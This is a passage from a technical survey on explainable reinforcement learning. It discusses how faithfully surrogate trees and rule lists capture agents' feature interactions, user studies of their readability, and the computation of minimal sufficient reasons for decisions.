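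Another approach is to change the network's inputs. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes tests that remove the features an explanation marks as important and measure how far the agent's performance falls. These tests check whether the network needs those features, but not how it combines them. Comparing single and joint removals isn't enough to show this if the outcome is an action. On the dry road, replacing speed alone or gap alone with a random value changes the teacher's action in a third of states, while replacing both changes it in half. The joint effect differs from the sum of the single effects, even though speed and gap don't interact in the score.

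*Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) mentions *internal fidelity*, which compares the features' Shapley values in the surrogate with those in the original model. Averaging these values can hide interactions, but comparing individual states can reveal them. If the features are independent and a score is additive, a feature's Shapley value depends only on that feature. In the braking agent's score, a speed of 0.8 has a Shapley value of 0.525 on a wet road and 0.375 on a dry one when states are spread evenly, so a surrogate that gives this speed the same Shapley value on both roads has lost the interaction.

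The most direct test for an interaction is to keep the gap fixed and calculate the score at two speeds, each on a dry and a wet road. A higher speed raises the braking agent's score twice as much on the wet road as on the dry one, but it raises the score equally on both roads for the additive surrogate that perfectly matched the recorded states.

If the surrogate gives only actions, researchers can compare the gaps at which it switches from coasting to braking, as long as the gap's own effect on the score is linear. When the speed rises from 0.2 to 0.4 on a wet road, the teacher's switching point moves from 0.4 to 0.8, while the surrogate's moves from 0.6 to 0.8. Neither the power-grid study nor the drone study includes such a comparison, so their fidelity figures don't show whether the trees kept the networks' interactions. The method requires querying the teacher on combinations of features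 that it may never encounter in practice, where its outputs may reveal little about its normal behaviour.

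## How well people can read lists and trees

A surrogate that matches its teacher is still a poor explanation if people misread it. Reading a list or tree can mean at least three tasks:

- *Tracing* one decision: given a state and the printed surrogate, work out which action it selects.
- *Predicting* behaviour: say what the agent will do in new situations without working through the rules each time.
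- *Grasping* the whole policy: answer general questions, such as whether a wet road ever changes what a fast car does.

Someone who is good at tracing decisions can still be bad at the other tasks. Tracing a decision through one of the 1,800-node drone trees from the previous section takes at most 15 comparisons, but a person could trace many decisions without learning how the drones generally behave.

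### Two studies of tracing

Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three aids for cart-pole: a discretised soft tree, a discretised rule list and a small neural network. Participants used each aid to work out the action in five states, then rated the aid from 1 to 7 on statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow". The researchers had simplified the network's weights to spare participants the arithmetic. Afterwards, participants saw the real network and consistently said they would have given up on it, even though it had no hidden layer.

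Participants rated the tree and the list clearly higher than the simplified network, and they finished faster with both. The test statistic for completion times was 26, out of a maximum of 30 for 15 people and three aids, so the aids ranked in the same order by speed for nearly everyone.

The study doesn't show whether trees or lists are easier to read. Compared with the network, the tree had the larger advantage in ratings (t = 6.02, against 4.24 for the list), but the list had the larger advantage in time (z = −5.23, against −4.07 for the tree). The implied differences between tree and list, 1.78 and 1.16, are too small to be significant. Silva and colleagues also don't report how many answers were correct. Cart-pole has only two actions, so a person who guessed quickly would have been right about half the time.

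*ReShap* tested 50 people on a tree fitted to an agent that plays MsPacman. The full tree earned almost exactly the same return as the agent. In RoadRunner, the tree earned 102.7% of its agent's return, and in Lunar Lander 81.8%. Parts of a tree can agree very closely with the agent. One MsPacman leaf covers 76,141 recorded states, and the agent took the leaf's action in about 99.7% of them.

Participants answered four questions, each about which action the tree selects for given feature values. The researchers recorded the answers and response times, then asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. They present the results as charts and don't compare the tree with another kind of surrogate.

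The study's results are hard to interpret for three reasons. First, a neural network computes the tree's 16 features from the screen, and they have no names. A participant can check whether a given value of feature 13 is at most 0.81 but can't guess this by looking at a new screen, so the study tests only whether people can trace a path through the tree. Second, the printed tree is cut to a depth of three, while the returns and agreement rates are for the full tree. Third, the four questions may come from a different version of the tree. They give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, but the printed tree starts with feature 13. Most of the values in the questions are also in the thousands, while the values that the paper works through for this game are below 13.

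Samples of this size are large enough to detect big differences. The 95% margin of error for the share of people who answer a question correctly is at most 14 percentage points with 50 participants and 25 with 15. But Silva and colleagues used only one tree and one list, so even with more participants, any difference between the two could be due to their size or layout rather than their form.

People who trace a tree correctly will still mispredict the agent in states where the tree differs from it. If people trace a tree correctly 90% of the time and the tree matches the agent in 80% of states, they will predict the agent's action in roughly 72% of states, plus a few where two mistakes cancel out. High trust ratings don't show that people can predict the agent. Most of the law students who saw the misleading bail rules in the previous section trusted them.

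### Measuring readability without participants

User studies are slow and expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, looked for substitutes that a computer can measure. They rewrite each policy as a plain Python program that carries out one operation after another, without calling any library. A linear policy for Mountain Car, for example, becomes three weighted sums of position and velocity, followed by comparisons to find the largest. They then take two measurements:

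- The time the program needs to choose one action stands for the effort of tracing a decision.
- The program's size in bytes stands for the effort of reading the whole policy.

Rewriting the policies matters because software libraries hide differences in size. Before they were rewritten, policies of the same type had almost the same measurements regardless of how many parameters they had. This contradicts an older finding that people's judgments of a tree's readability vary with its size.

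Kohler and colleagues fitted about 40,000 linear policies, trees, oblique trees and small neural networks to trained agents. Trees were easier to read than networks when judged by running time, but networks were sometimes easier than trees with a similar number of parameters when judged by size in bytes. The two measures can disagree because a tree uses only one path per decision. A balanced tree with 64 leaves contains 63 tests but needs only six of them for any one state, whereas a network uses all its weights every time.

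No type of policy offered the best combination of return and readability in every environment. A network was best in Lunar Lander and a tree was best in Pong, whichever measure the researchers used. In Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 state features, none of the fitted policies reached the score that counted as solving the game.

The ranking by running time agrees with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than equations. This supports using running time to compare types of policy, but it doesn't show that a program that runs twice as fast is twice as easy to trace. Running time probably understates the difficulty of oblique splits, because multiplying two decimals is quick for a computer but tedious for a person. Size in bytes can be misleading too, since replacing "s[0]" with "speed" makes a program longer but easier to read. Neither measure shows whether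 people can predict the policy's actions without the program in front of them, or whether they know what the features mean. The language-model judges in the *ORCAID* experiments could take wording into account, but nobody has checked their ratings against people's.

Ringer and Tokic use a simpler measure, the number of leaves, and plot it against return as they prune trees that start with up to 1,024 leaves. They compare three methods. The first caps the depth, and the second turns a node into a leaf if nearly all its states have the same action. The third removes a batch of the nodes the policy visits least, runs the policy again, and keeps the cut if the return stays above a moving limit. If not, it halves the batch and tries again, which protects rarely visited nodes that matter for the return.

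This third method did best on most tasks. It reduced a cart-pole tree from eight leaves to six without loss. In the continuous version of Lunar Lander, it produced these trees, among others:

| Leaves | Average return |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 |
| 121 | 136.8 |
| 32 | 206.4 |
| 29 | 185.3 |

The 32-leaf tree earned higher returns than the 121-leaf tree it was cut from. Returns varied a lot between episodes, so part of this difference may be due to chance, but most of the original tree was evidently unnecessary for landing.

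Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that leaf count may be an inadequate measure of how easily people understand a tree, that a larger tree with clear features may be easier to understand than a smaller one, and that user studies are still needed. Leaf count also doesn't distinguish between tracing one decision and reading the whole tree. A balanced tree with 32 leaves takes five tests per decision, while one that branches on only one side can take 31. Because the method accepts cuts based on return, a smaller tree may also describe the teacher less well.

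### Conditions that a list leaves out

Because the first matching rule decides, rule k in a list with antecedents A₁, A₂ and so on applies exactly when

Aₖ and not A₁ and not A₂ … and not Aₖ₋₁.

The three-rule braking list from the first section shows how much this adds:

| Rule as printed | Full condition | Probability of braking |
|---|---|---|
| Speed > 0.5 | Speed > 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Else wet and gap < 0.5 | Speed ≤ 0.5, wet and gap < 0.5 | 0.75 |
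| Else | Speed ≤ 0.5, and either dry or gap ≥ 0.5 | 0.25 |

The printed list contains three conditions and the full version contains seven. A reader who looks only at the second rule will conclude that the car brakes 75% of the time when the road is wet and the gap is below 0.5. The true figure is 87.5%, because fast cars always brake in those states and the first rule already covers them.

The "or" in the last row is a bigger problem in longer lists. A rule with two conditions can fail in two ways, so up to 2⁹ = 512 combinations of failures can lead to the tenth rule in a list of such rules. Someone trying to understand the whole policy has to consider all of them, while someone tracing a single decision only has to check the earlier rules against one state.

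### Tests that a tree didn't need

A tree doesn't leave conditions out, since each path shows every test on the way to its leaf, but some of those tests may be unnecessary. In the tree version of the braking list, a slow car on a wet road with a gap of 0.7 coasts after three tests. The test for wetness is unnecessary, because a slow car on a dry road coasts too.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, compare such paths with *minimal sufficient reasons*. A reason is sufficient if the feature values in it guarantee the action, whatever the other features are. It is minimal if dropping any one of those values removes the guarantee. A state can have several minimal reasons, and they needn't be equally long. For the braking policy, taking the likelier action in each case, the printed rule, the path and the minimal reason often differ:

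| State | Printed rule | Path in the tree | Minimal reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast car, dry road | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Slow, wet, gap 0.3 | Wet, gap < 0.5 | Slow, wet, gap < 0.5 | Wet, gap < 0.5 |
| Slow, wet, gap 0.7 | None ("else") | Slow, wet, gap ≥ 0.5 | Slow, gap ≥ 0.5 |
| Slow, dry, gap 0.3 | None ("else") | Slow, dry | Slow, dry |

A list can therefore make a decision seem to depend on fewer features than it does, and a tree can make it seem to depend on more. Either is a problem for a reader who wants to know which features act together.

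A path in a tree can contain arbitrarily many unnecessary tests. Izza and colleagues use the function from the earlier example, in which a car brakes if both sensors in any pair detect an obstacle. Suppose the car has two pairs and only the second sensor is off. The path tests all four sensors, although the last two are enough to make the car brake. With ten pairs, a path can contain 20 tests when only two sensors matter. The extra tests can't be removed from the tree, because they help determine the action in other states.

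Izza and colleagues also found that in some trees that standard software had learned from public datasets, paths with unnecessary tests covered as much as 98% of all possible inputs. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) later found unnecessary tests in trees from textbooks and in trees that were provably optimal for their size. They also proved that only a very restricted class of functions has trees without such tests.

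### Finding a minimal reason

For a tree, a simple procedure finds a minimal reason:

1. Start with all the conditions on the path that the state follows.
2. Pick one condition and check whether the others still contradict every path that leads to a different action.
3. If they do, drop the condition.
4. Repeat until each remaining condition has been checked.

For the slow car on a wet road with a gap of 0.3, two paths lead to coasting. One requires a dry road and the other requires a gap of at least 0.5. "Wet" rules out the first and "gap < 0.5" rules out the second, so the explanation doesn't need "slow". The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the tree and is negligible in practice.

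Minimal reasons are harder to find for lists than for trees. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can find one for every list unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Part of their proof shows that it can be hard even to tell whether a list ever selects a given action. Any logical puzzle made of requirements such as "A or B or not C" can be turned into a list with one rule for each requirement, which makes the car coast if that requirement fails, and a default of braking. The car brakes in some state exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and finding out whether such puzzles have solutions is NP-complete. In a tree, one only has to look for a leaf labelled "brake". Finding minimal reasons is also hard for unordered rule sets.

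The rule that applies may not even contain the shortest reason. One of Ignatiev and Marques-Silva's examples, adapted to the car, is:

1. If the road is wet and the car is fast, brake.
2. Else if the road ahead is clear, coast.
3. Else brake.

When a fast car on a wet road has an obstacle ahead, the first rule makes it brake. But the obstacle alone is a sufficient reason to brake, because the only rule for coasting requires a clear road. A reader who stops at the first rule will miss this.

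A sufficient reason for a list's decision is always easy to find by combining the conditions in the rule that applied with one failed condition from each earlier rule. If each rule has two conditions and the tenth rule applied, this gives up to 11 conditions. The hard part is working out which of them are unnecessary.

This difficulty is a worst case, and software works well in practice. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva trained 360 lists of between 6 and 2,055 rules with CN2, the rule learner that Coppens and colleagues adapted for agents. A solver for logical formulas found every minimal reason for every case in the data, within 30 minutes per list. Most cases had only one minimal reason. The researchers left out lists from methods such as CORELS because those had only a couple of rules. A computer can therefore print a minimal reason next to each decision of a surrogate list or tree that is short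 enough to read.

Such a reason guarantees only the surrogate's action. "Slow and dry" is sufficient for the braking list to coast, but the teacher brakes in some of those states. In a probabilistic list, the reason also doesn't guarantee the action's probability. If the road is wet and the gap is below 0.5, braking is always the more likely action, but its probability is 0.875 for a fast car and 0.75 for a slow one. A reason for the 0.75 must also include the speed.
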